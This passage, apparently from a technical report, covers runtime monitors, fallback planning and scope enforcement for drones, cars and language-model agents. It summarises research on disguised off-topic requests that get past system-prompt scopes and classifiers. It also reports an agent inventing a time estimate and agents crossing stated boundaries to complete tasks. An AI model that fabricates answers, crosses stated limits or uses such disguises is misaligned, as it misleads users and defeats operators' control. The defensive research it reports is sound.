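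Updating a Lyapunov density model would be harder. Its first condition depends on f, the system's response to each action, so a change in the brakes can invalidate G. G has no braking-force parameter for an engineer to correct, so fixing it requires new recordings of the changed vehicle. A density check would not necessarily detect the problem either, because a car with worn brakes can approach a junction at a familiar speed and distance.

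Comparing predictions with results could catch some of these changes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that predicts the next state, compares it with the actual next state, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. The filter evaluates safety for the worst state within the current margin of error. Such a filter could respond to unreported brake wear, but only after the car had braked at least once and stopped later than predicted.

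## Handling inputs that fall outside the range

Even a controller that steers back towards familiar inputs will sometimes receive unfamiliar ones, for example when a car runs into fog. When a detector rejects an input, the system can drop it, ask for a better one, hand the decision to a person, or switch from the learned controller to a simpler fallback. Each of these responses can be dangerous in some circumstances.

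Dropping an input is safe only if the system can wait. A program that sorts loan applications can leave a rejected one until Monday. A car moving at 30 metres a second, with a camera that takes thirty frames a second, travels one metre between frames, so it can hold its course through one rejected frame. After ninety rejected frames in a row, it has driven 90 metres without fresh information.

Asking for a better input works only if someone can supply one. A nurse can retake a blurred photograph of an eye, but a second photograph won't help if the patient's lens is cloudy. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad input will be accepted. If a detector accepts 5% of bad photographs and its errors are independent, a patient whose photographs are all bad has a 14% chance of getting one accepted within three attempts.

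A person who takes over has to be paying attention and needs enough time to understand the situation. The number of inputs waiting for review also matters. The detector in the earlier example, which rejects 5,450 of 100,000 inputs, creates about 180 hours of work if each rejection takes two minutes to handle. Waymo's confirmation requests built up in a similar queue during the San Francisco power cut.

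A fallback can act without waiting for anyone, but it is also a controller with its own validated range. It has to work from whatever state the system is in when it takes over, using only the information that is still reliable. For example, if engineers tested emergency braking only on dry roads, it is a doubtful fallback for a car that has just driven onto ice.

### Keeping the fallback within reach

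In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish safe failures, such as a faulty train stopping, from unsafe ones, such as a crash. They think engineers can't currently understand learned components well enough to rule out faults, so they recommend guarding these components with simpler systems that engineers do understand. They concede that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs AI to see other vehicles, so the guard may fail for the same reason as the component it protects.

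A train can usually stop where it is, but a drone over a busy road can't land there, and if its camera has failed, it may not be able to find a better place. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by having the controller plan an escape route while the camera still works.

They begin with the information still available after the failure. Their simulated drone uses vision to estimate its position, while other sensors report its orientation and velocity. A recovery set is a set of safe states that the system can stay in indefinitely using only the remaining measurements, despite any disturbance within known limits. For this drone, the recovery set is the ground on either side of the road, where it no longer needs vision once it has landed and switched off its motors.

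At every time step, the controller plans two sequences of actions. One continues the task, and the other, the escape plan, reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without using the camera. Both plans must start with the same action, which the controller carries out. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the drone follows the rest of the escape plan, which was made when the drone last had a reliable estimate of its position. Otherwise, the controller makes a new pair of plans. It can always find a valid pair, because it could reuse the rest of the old escape plan and add one more step inside the recovery set.

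The escape plan has to allow for wind and ordinary errors in the position estimate, so the controller works out every state the drone might reach under the plan and requires all of them to be safe. Engineers choose how large an error counts as ordinary. Raising this limit makes the drone fly more cautiously all the time but triggers the fallback less often.

In one simulation, the drone had to cross the road to reach its goal. It slowed down, stayed within reach of a landing spot on the near side, and crossed only when it had found a plan that ended on the far side. Another controller, which planned its landing only after vision failed, landed the drone on the road. Keeping a fallback within reach slows the drone on every trip, even when the camera works perfectly.

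The right fallback also depends on the task. In a second simulation, the drone lost its vision while landing, and the safe response was to climb away. The drone crashed when its controller assumed that its vision would always work. Sinha and colleagues gave their drone a perfect monitor in both simulations, so these results show only the value of the planning.

### Calibrating the monitor for a taxiing aircraft

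Sinha and colleagues tested an imperfect monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of that line. The researchers trained the network on 40,000 labelled images, all from clear mornings, and then added rain, snow and darkness. In a demonstration without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 simulated aircraft ran off the runway.

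A fault was an error of more than 7 degrees or 1.3 metres in the network's estimate. The monitor couldn't measure this error directly during use, so it used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a sign of a fault. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which requires only the aircraft's speed, and the wheel sensors still measured that correctly.

To choose the alarm threshold, the researchers first recorded 100 runs in which a supervisor program had access to the aircraft's true position. At the first fault in a run, the supervisor triggered the fallback and the researchers noted the autoencoder's score. This let them collect examples of faults without any aircraft leaving the runway.

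Let n be the number of faults recorded this way, and let h be the number of them with a higher score than the current image. Leaving aside ties, the monitor raises an alarm when

(h + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small number that the engineer chooses. The chance that the monitor gives no alarm by the time a fault occurs is then at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of recorded faults and the distribution of faults in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is zero if the distribution has not changed.

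With n = 49 and δ = 3%, the first two terms give 3% + 2% = 5%. The rule raises an alarm when the current score exceeds the second-lowest of the 49 recorded scores. The monitor misses a new fault only if the fault's score is one of the two lowest when ranked with the 49 recorded scores, so the chance of a miss is 2/50 = 4%, slightly below the bound.

Sinha and colleagues use the same ranking argument that Christensen and colleagues used for their kernel-based operational design domain (ODD), but they rank faults instead of acceptable inputs. Ranking faults limits misses but leaves false alarms unbounded, while ranking acceptable inputs limits only false rejections. The limit on misses is more useful for a safety case, but it requires examples of failure. A 1% bound takes at least 100 recorded faults, or about 5,000 runs if a fault occurs in one run in fifty.

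The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 49 faults, roughly one calibration in twenty would produce a monitor that misses more than 9% of faults, because of chance variation in the recorded scores. An operator who will calibrate once and then use the monitor across a whole fleet should probably collect more faults than the formula requires.

The third term, TV, is the hardest to control. Suppose the recorded faults all come from rain, snow and darkness, but 10% of the faults in use come from low sun, which the calibration runs never included. TV is then at least 10%, so the bound rises from 5% to at least 15%. Sinha and colleagues say that nobody can bound this term tightly without further assumptions. It is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller with the supervisor in charge of the alarm.

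The researchers then tested the monitor on 900 new runs with the same mix of weather. The miss rate stayed below the bound at every setting they tried. The monitor raised few alarms in runs without a fault, even with the bound as low as 5%. With the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The remaining stops were unnecessary in hindsight, mostly because the network's estimate can exceed the error limit without sending the aircraft off the runway.

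Sinha and colleagues emphasise that 100 runs are far fewer than the 40,000 images they needed for training. The saving is smaller than those numbers suggest, since each run contains many images and the supervisor has to know the true position throughout. It is still large, because the number of faults needed doesn't grow with the size of the network.

A stopped aircraft is safe here only because the simulation's sole requirement was to stay on the runway. At a real airport, another aircraft might be about to land on that runway. The method also has no way to resume normal operation after an alarm, so someone would have to move the aircraft.

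### Warning before the limit

An alarm at the moment of a fault is early enough for a controller that already has an escape plan, but other systems need earlier warning so that a driver has time to look up or a car has time to slow down. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) presents a method for learning monitors that predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its operational design domain. The method improves a monitor by finding cases it gets wrong and learning from them.

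A sequence of readings helps because a single reading doesn't show how fast the system is approaching its limit. The landing-pad drone that Torens and colleagues studied had a height limit of 50 metres and a warning at 45. The warning comes five seconds before the drone reaches the limit if it is climbing at 1 metre a second, but only half a second before if it is climbing at 10.

A monitor that estimates the climb rate v from several readings can warn at height z as soon as

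(50 − z)/v ≤ t,

where t is the time that the fallback needs. With t = 3 seconds and v = 5 metres a second, the warning comes at 35 metres. Many drones that pass 35 metres at that speed would have levelled off anyway, so earlier warnings also mean more false ones.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) warns drivers too late when fog, dust or glare degrades its cameras. The system steers and brakes but needs a driver who is ready to take over. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into the software that should detect the degradation and alert the driver to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

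NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD concerns nine crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that Tesla told regulators newer software would have prevented three of the nine. These cars rely on cameras alone to spot hazards, so the warning software has to assess the cameras largely from their own images, which is the dependence that Bloomfield and Rushby warn about.

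### Driver assistance outside its design conditions

No alert is needed if the system can't be switched on outside the conditions it was designed for. In 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents but can't order changes, recommended that six carmakers limit driver assistance in this way. By January 2020, it had rated the responses of Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo as acceptable, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). Tesla had sent no official response.

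Tesla gave its reasons in a later investigation, arguing that operational design domain limits don't apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where using the system is acceptable. Tesla's owner's manual described its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, as designed for highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it on any road with adequate lane markings.

In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The five miles of road around the crash had 34 side roads and driveways. The car was travelling at 69 mph and detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. The NTSB found that, at that speed, the first warning would have come about 25 seconds after the car stopped detecting hands, when it would have travelled nearly 800 metres.

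NTSB had also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers build in these limits. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so and would act if it found a defect. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reports that four years after the original recommendations, NTSB's chair wrote to Tesla that the company still hadn't responded to them. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise*.

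Ford restricts its hands-free mode to roads that the company has mapped and approved. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) praises this restriction, but the restriction did not prevent the two crashes investigators examined. Both happened at night in early 2024, when Fords travelling at more than 70 mph hit stationary cars, and three people died. One of the Fords was in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit.

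The investigators concluded that this combination of darkness, high speed and a stationary car was probably beyond what the Fords' collision avoidance could handle. Ford had approved the roads, so the restriction worked as designed, but it left out conditions that mattered. A list of approved roads is a much narrower safeguard than a full ODD, and a car can easily measure two of the missing conditions, speed and darkness.

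The crashes also show how unreliable a person can be as the fallback. In the first one, the driver looked at the road for one of the last five seconds, in three short glances that each reset the timer for the distraction alert. NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. In one survey it describes, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their driver assistance as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Tesla argues that the driver chooses the operating environment, but this leaves the restriction to someone whom the system encourages to stop paying attention.

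As of March 2026, the NTSB found that the US had no comprehensive guidelines for this kind of automation. It recommended that the Department of Transportation issue some, including maximum speeds based on what a system can handle. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking switched on during assisted driving and to allow less speeding. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, CBT News reported.

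### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Rejecting inputs to keep a system's error rate low can still burden the people who depend on it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used an AI system to detect diabetic eye disease. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs that nurses took of patients' eyes because the image quality was poor.

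Many clinics couldn't darken the room where they took the photographs, and the poor lighting spoiled some of the images. Nurses spent time on retakes, and if those failed, the patient had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean a long journey and time off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they could see that a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye.

Caution about photographs unlike those in the system's training data was justified, and referring the patient was safer than dropping the case. A cloudy lens in the eye can ruin a photograph and also need treatment, so some patients with unusable images may be among those who most need a doctor. But each rejection burdened the patient and the nurse. Darkening the room would have helped more than loosening the threshold, because it would have improved the photographs while keeping the system within its validated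 range.

A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, had specialists check every image as well. Of its 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for eye disease, an unusable image or poor eyesight. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Having a specialist read every image is a strong safeguard for a trial, but it would remove much of the reason for using AI where specialists are scarce.

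### The legal duty on input data

The clinic would share responsibility for the photographs under Article 26(4) of the EU AI Act, which applies to deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their work. To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A clinic that takes its own photographs has much more control than a bank that lets customers write to it in their own words, although the bank still chooses which messages to pass to the system.

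A deployer can't meet this duty without knowing what inputs the system can handle. The Act therefore requires the provider's instructions to include specifications for the input data where appropriate. These provisions largely don't apply to cars because cars have separate approval rules.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

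### A software agent with its task half done

A software agent can stop at any moment without causing a collision, but it may leave a task half done. Suppose a language-model agent is moving a traveller to a later flight. It cancels the old ticket and then opens a web page that the detector rejects. If the agent halts there, the traveller has no flight. If it instead books the new seat before cancelling the old one, a halt between the two steps leaves the traveller with two tickets, which is expensive but fixable.

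Agents will often have to handle rejected inputs. If an agent reads 40 inputs during a task and the detector wrongly rejects 1% of acceptable inputs, about a third of tasks will have at least one false rejection. The agent can skip some rejected inputs, such as one search result among ten, but skipping can be harmful, for instance if the rejected page announced a change to the refund rules.

Sinha and colleagues' idea of a recovery set carries over fairly well to AI agents. The set would contain the states in which the work can be left until someone looks at it. Holding two fully refundable tickets might qualify, but holding a free reservation that lapses at midnight does not, unless a person or a simple program will deal with it before then. Before each step that changes something, the operator's software can check that the agent could still reach one of these states afterward.

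The check depends on what each step does. Software can restore a deleted file from a copy, and a company can refund a payment at some cost, but nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read. The agent should therefore leave irreversible steps until it has read everything it needs, so that fewer inputs can interrupt it after it has taken one.

The aircraft could brake without its camera, and an agent's fallback should likewise work without the model. If the rejected text has already reached the model, it may also influence how the model cleans up. Ordinary software can instead record each change, and how to reverse it, before the agent makes it. Databases offer a version of this, called a transaction, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. But a transaction can't undo changes in another company's systems, so the airline's cancellation would stand even if the agent's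 own database were restored.

When the fallback is a person, they need to know which steps the agent has completed, which remain, and which deadlines are pending. This information should come from the software's log, since the agent's own summary may repeat whatever misled the agent.

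## Limiting what users can ask of a language-model agent

The validated range of a language-model agent has to come from tests of the agent as it will be used, with the same model, instructions and tools. If testers tried a shop's refund agent only in English and German, its error rate in Portuguese is unknown, however fluent the model is. The model's training data are too broad to define the range, because they cover most subjects that people write about. The refund agent's model was also trained on poems, tax law and computer code, so a filter based on perplexity, or any other score of how familiar a text is to the model, would let nearly everything through.

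### A range statement for a refund agent

The shop can write down the range much as an engineer writes an operational design domain (ODD) for a car. The statement below is for an imaginary agent tested in 3,000 conversations.

| | Inside the range | Share of the test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Explaining the refund rules; checking a refund's progress; refunding up to €100 | 40%; 35%; 25% |
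| Customers | Logged in, with an order from the last 90 days | 100% |
| Languages | English; German | 80%; 20% |
| Length | Up to 300 words a message and ten messages a conversation | 100% |
| Attachments | None; one photograph of the item | 85%; 15% |

The range also depends on combinations of inputs, as it does with a car's speed and turning radius. If testers attached photographs only to English requests, a German request with a photograph is outside the range.

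The shares show how much evidence there is for each row. By the earlier calculation, 3,000 conversations without a failure support an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate for this mix. The 600 German tests alone support a limit of only about 0.5%.

A request can be in scope but outside the validated range, such as a refund request in Portuguese. Some requests are also hard to classify. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes questions that fit the conversation but go beyond the agent's task. In its example, an agent asks a colleague for permission to delete some code repositories. The colleague replies with a question the agent lacks the information to answer, and the agent makes up an estimate of one to two weeks. A customer might similarly ask the refund agent when a jacket will be back in stock. Testers should include such questions and check that the agent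 declines them.

### An operational layer

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking an agent against an ODD while it works. The first layer compares the agent's plan with the user's instructions and the operator's policies, the second, operational layer checks whether current conditions are inside the ODD, and the third supervises each action as it happens.

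The ODD in this proposal has five parts. Three are also used for vehicles: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can detect, and context such as the time of day. The other two are rules about who may authorise what, and social limits such as privacy. The operational layer decides whether the agent may act and sets an autonomy envelope: a level of autonomy, a list of permitted actions and tools, and a limit on how much work the agent may do before the next checkpoint. If conditions worsen, the layer narrows the envelope or hands over to a person.

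The paper's example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the operational layer blocks that visit. The corridor to another room is dim but still inside the ODD, so the robot may use it at reduced speed. For the refund agent, the layer might allow refunds on a normal day but only questions about the rules while the payment system is faulty.

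If each of the three layers works with probability 99%, all three work with probability at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97%, even if their failures are linked. But the proposal includes no experiments, and Bensalem and colleagues say nobody yet has a sound way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents, whose steps depend on one another. Operators would also have to re-estimate them whenever the underlying model changed. Another open problem is turning informal instructions and policies into something software can check. This is the main problem for a refund agent, because its inputs are mostly free text.

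### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest way to enforce a scope is to state it in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 agents, including a bank helper and a travel booker. Each prompt listed what the agent may and may not do and gave a set reply for everything else. They ran the agents on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on several closed ones.

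Each agent received three kinds of request in English, Chinese and Hindi:

- 50 proper requests per language, which three people had checked against the agent's policies;
- 3,351 ordinary off-topic questions per language, taken from a collection of factual exam questions;
- the same 3,351 questions in disguise.

A language model wrote the disguises. For the bank helper, it might turn a chemistry question into a form-filling task, list the four answer choices as transaction codes, and add a warning that a refusal would spoil a compliance audit. These are the English results for some of the larger models.

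| Model | Proper requests accepted | Ordinary off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32% | 80.42% | 35.82% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% |
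| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% |

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on Qwen-3 235B and receives 6,000 requests a day, including 300 off-topic ones, 30 of which are disguised. The agent would answer about 2 of the 270 undisguised off-topic requests (0.68%) and about 21 of the 30 disguised ones (71.3%). Disguised requests are a tenth of the off-topic total but make up more than nine-tenths of the 23 that the agent answers. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates, the agent would answer one off-topic request every two days. Both models' totals depend on this mix of requests, which an attacker can change.

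Answering a chemistry question does a shop little harm, but Lei and colleagues treat it as a sign that the operator has lost control of the agent. That seems fair for the disguised requests, since similar wording could also disguise a request for a refund above the limit. The benchmark doesn't test requests like the refund, so it can't show how often they would succeed. A high score also doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its scope. Using a further disguise, which they keep secret, the researchers got agents built on ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus to answer coding questions outside their scope.

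Answering one disguised request also made an agent more likely to answer the next. In a test with a human-resources agent, Llama-3.3 70B at first refused 69% of disguised requests, far above its average across all 21 agents. After it had answered one, it refused only 3%. Qwen-3 30B's refusal rate fell from 95% to 70%. An operator could therefore start a new conversation after detecting an out-of-scope request, so that the agent no longer reads the earlier exchange.

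The effect of letting a model reason before it answers was less clear. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, and on ordinary off-topic questions it did lower the Qwen-3 models' average refusal rate, from 74% to 50%. But on disguised questions the average rose slightly, from 18% to 23%, and Qwen-3 30B's rate rose from 24% to 93%. An operator can't assume a model's results without reasoning will hold once reasoning is switched on.

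### Better prompts and further training

The wording of the system prompt strongly affects which requests an agent refuses. Lei and colleagues divided their prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. With only the first part, which introduces the agent, Mistral 24B refused 7% of disguised requests. With four parts it refused 31%, with five 72%, and with all eight 77%. In the published bank prompt, the fifth part deals with attempts to manipulate the agent, so explicit rules about manipulation probably helped most. But as the prompt grew, Mistral went from accepting 91% of proper requests to accepting 72%.

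The researchers also tried adding a reminder after the user's message. The P-ground version instructs the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The Q-ground version instructs it to first reduce the request to its shortest form, which removes much of the disguise. The table below shows the results in English. Each cell gives the share of proper requests accepted, then the share of disguised requests refused.

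| Model | No reminder | Q-ground | P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% / 4.2% | 91.4% / 37.1% | 98.3% / 85.4% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% / 24.0% | 88.6% / 73.3% | 86.2% / 96.8% |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1% / 27.8% | 90.8% / 75.1% | 84.4% / 80.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% / 18.2% | 92.7% / 19.5% | 37.1% / 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% / 63.4% | 98.4% / 74.5% | 98.2% / 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% / 37.3% | 81.9% / 70.6% | 56.6% / 93.8% |

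For Llama and Qwen, P-ground is a large improvement with almost no loss of proper requests. For Gemma and Flash-Lite, it would make the agent turn away around half of its proper customers. Results also don't carry over from one language to another. P-ground raised Mistral's acceptance of proper requests in English but cut it from 75% to 30% in Chinese. The full text of both reminders also makes the model answer yes or no before it replies, which may account for some of the gain. The disguises had been written without the reminders in mind, so an attacker who knew of the reminders might do better.

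Further training can make the model itself reject requests outside its scope. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on small models. In one comparison, a model with only a system prompt rejected 42% of irrelevant requests of kinds not included in its training. A method called circuit breakers raised this to 79%. It trains the model to produce internal values for irrelevant requests that are unrelated to the usual ones, which disrupts the answer. The values for permitted requests stay the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of refusals worked best when the examples were varied.

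Lei and colleagues had much less success with fine-tuning. After they trained Qwen-3 4B on 2,000 examples from ten invented assistants, its refusal rate for ordinary off-topic questions fell from 60% to 3%. They tried to teach a model to respect whatever scope its prompt describes, whereas Yunis and colleagues trained each model for a fixed set of tasks, which is probably easier. The shop needs only a fixed set of tasks, but it would have to retrain the model whenever they changed.

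### Requests that are partly in scope

Newer models have trouble with requests that are only partly allowed. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 real requests to deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one of the operator's policies. For example, a customer with diabetes might ask which lunch to order when the chatbot may describe the dishes but may not give personal medical advice. The chatbot should then describe the dishes and decline to give the medical advice.

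The researchers wrote 900 such requests for 30 invented companies, put each company's policies in the system prompt, and had another model judge the replies. They also split the requests into single-policy parts. The five models in this comparison made errors on 2.4% to 4.2% of the parts, while error rates on the combined requests ranged from 15.9% to 49.3%. GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models in the full test at 15.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.3%. Most models did worst when they had to ask for something, such as proof of identity, before they could help.

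Longer requests had about the same error rate as shorter ones, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Because the researchers selected combinations likely to cause trouble, ordinary customers would see fewer errors. Still, public chatbots run by three city governments failed 44 of 90 tests of the same kind. A tester who tries each rule separately will therefore overestimate how well the agent follows all of them together.

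Agents may also cross a stated boundary to finish an in-scope task. In the security tasks of *ScopeBench* (2026), agents did so in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model, when there was no other way to reach the goal.

### A separate scope classifier

An operator can put a second model in front of the agent to decide which requests to let through. General safety classifiers are of little use here because they check for a fixed list of harms. *DynaGuard* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot offering refunds it shouldn't, which falls far outside such lists.

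*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a scope classifier that Uber uses in production. The classifier is a language model that reads a message to the agent and a description of the agent's job, then outputs "allow" or "block". A second check does the same for the agent's reply. The researchers tested different job descriptions on messages to and from four agents, which handled office work, team chat, banking and travel. Most of the off-topic messages were valid requests for one of the other three agents, so they looked like normal requests.

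| What the classifier receives | Off-topic messages blocked | Attacks blocked | Proper messages blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted requests | 83.3% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 96.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% |

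A list of forbidden requests stops most attacks but few off-topic messages, since nobody can list everything that a travel agent shouldn't discuss. A list of permitted requests resembles the shop's range statement, and the results suggest that it is worth writing carefully. Pal and colleagues revised the list after studying the classifier's mistakes on the benchmark, which may have inflated the third row's results somewhat. They also ran a check on held-out messages.

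If the shop added this classifier and its errors were independent of the agent's, the number of off-topic requests getting through would fall from 23 a day to one or two. That estimate is optimistic, because the classifier is also a language model reading the same text, and a disguise that works on one may work on the other. In the worst case, all 21 disguised requests would still get through. The classifier would also block about 205 of the 5,700 proper requests, on top of the roughly 54 that Qwen-3 235B already refuses. In Uber's own use, the false rejection rate is below 1%, which for the shop would mean fewer than 57 proper requests blocked a day.

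A classifier that can only allow or block also handles mixed requests badly. Uber's classifier blocked 92% of messages that combined a proper request with an improper one. Blocking the whole message is sensible when the improper part is an attack, but a customer who asks to return a kettle and adds a question about the weather gets no help with the return.

The check is fast, taking a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds in load tests. Smaller models were too inaccurate; one with three billion parameters wrongly blocked between a third and a half of proper requests. A length limit keeps the delay predictable by rejecting the longest 2.1% of inputs before they reach the classifier. The evaluation covers only single messages, not improper requests spread over several turns.

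The classifier also has a validated range. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained small classifiers for Singapore's government on artificial examples of system prompts paired with user requests. On new examples from the same source, the best one caught 99% of off-topic requests. On a separate collection of jailbreak prompts, which count as off-topic for a narrow agent, it caught 68%.

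### Menus and forms

A menu removes most of the uncertainty about what a user may send. The refund agent's customer could choose an order from a list, then one of eight reasons, one of three conditions for the item and one of two ways to receive the money. That makes 48 combinations for each order, which is few enough to test them all. Because the customer doesn't type anything, they also can't disguise an unrelated request, such as one for a poem, as a refund request.

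A form doesn't restrict what customers submit through a free-text box or photo upload. It also fails customers whose problem isn't listed. Some will choose the nearest option, so the agent receives a familiar input that misdescribes the case, and the shop may never find out.

Some systems let customers write freely, then match each message to one of a fixed set of tasks. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a bank's assistant that screens each message for violations, then uses an intent classifier to send it to an agent for a particular task, such as payments. This limits what can happen after the match, but the match can be wrong. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for steering conversations, has the same weakness. Developers specify the permitted conversations in a formal language, but the toolkit chooses which rule to apply by text similarity and enforces it by prompting a model. According to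 *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), enforcement is therefore still probabilistic.

### Limiting the outputs instead

As long as users can write freely, some disguised requests will get past the checks, and a theorem shows that for some models no efficient prompt filter can catch them all. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, therefore limit the agent's replies instead. Their method, VALID, gives a mathematical bound on the probability of an off-topic reply that holds for every prompt.

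VALID uses two models. L is the capable model that writes the replies. G, the guide, is a much smaller model trained only on text from the permitted domain, and it never sees the user's prompt. For a prompt x:

1. L writes a reply y, which is N tokens long.
2. The software compares the probability that each model gives to this reply. It accepts y if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the operator chooses.
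3. If the reply fails, L tries again, up to T times in total. After that the system declines to answer.

An off-topic reply usually fails because G finds it far less likely than L does. Let M be the whole system. The probability that it gives the reply y then satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The bound holds because the check limits each attempt. On any one attempt, L produces y with probability L(y | x). If that is more than 2^(kN) · G(y), the check rejects y and the system never sends it. Otherwise, the attempt produces y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the probability that the system sends y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so rewording the prompt can't raise it.

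If k = 5, T = 1 and G gives an off-topic reply of 50 tokens an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰ per token (about one in a thousand), the bound is 2^(250 − 500) = 2⁻²⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. If an on-topic reply of the same length averages 2⁻⁴ per token, the bound is 2⁵⁰, which is more than 1 and so doesn't restrict the reply. The bound protects less against short off-topic replies. For one of four tokens with the same average probability as the first example, it is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

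Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, L had eight billion parameters and G had 184 million. They used non-medical questions and answers as the off-topic set. With a single attempt per prompt, they could bound the probability of every reply in that set at 10⁻⁵ if they accepted a false rejection rate of 15%.

VALID lowered L's score on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge, from 73.4% to 66.7% with the bound at 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with the bound at 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted toward the score only if L answered it correctly and the check accepted the reference answer. The operator also has to train G and run it on every reply, though a small G adds little computation compared with running L. Allowing more attempts, T, recovers some of the lost answers and raises the bound only in proportion to T.

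The bound applies to each off-topic reply separately, so the chance of getting any off-topic reply at all can be much higher. A service that answers ten requests a second handles about 315 million a year. With a bound of 10⁻⁹, a particular off-topic reply would appear at most about once in three years, but a thousand different replies, each at the limit, could together appear 315 times a year. There are far more than a thousand ways to word an off-topic answer. Most replies in the tests had much tighter bounds than the worst one, so the real total is probably lower. Nobody can calculate it, because the off-topic replies can't all be listed and the researchers checked only a finite sample.

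G scores answers without the prompt, which causes other mistakes. It gives "once a year" the same score whether the question is about tax returns, where the answer is good, or showers, where it is bad. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject in its answer. They also concede that a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. In the refund agent's domain, "your refund is approved" and "your refund is not approved" would both pass.

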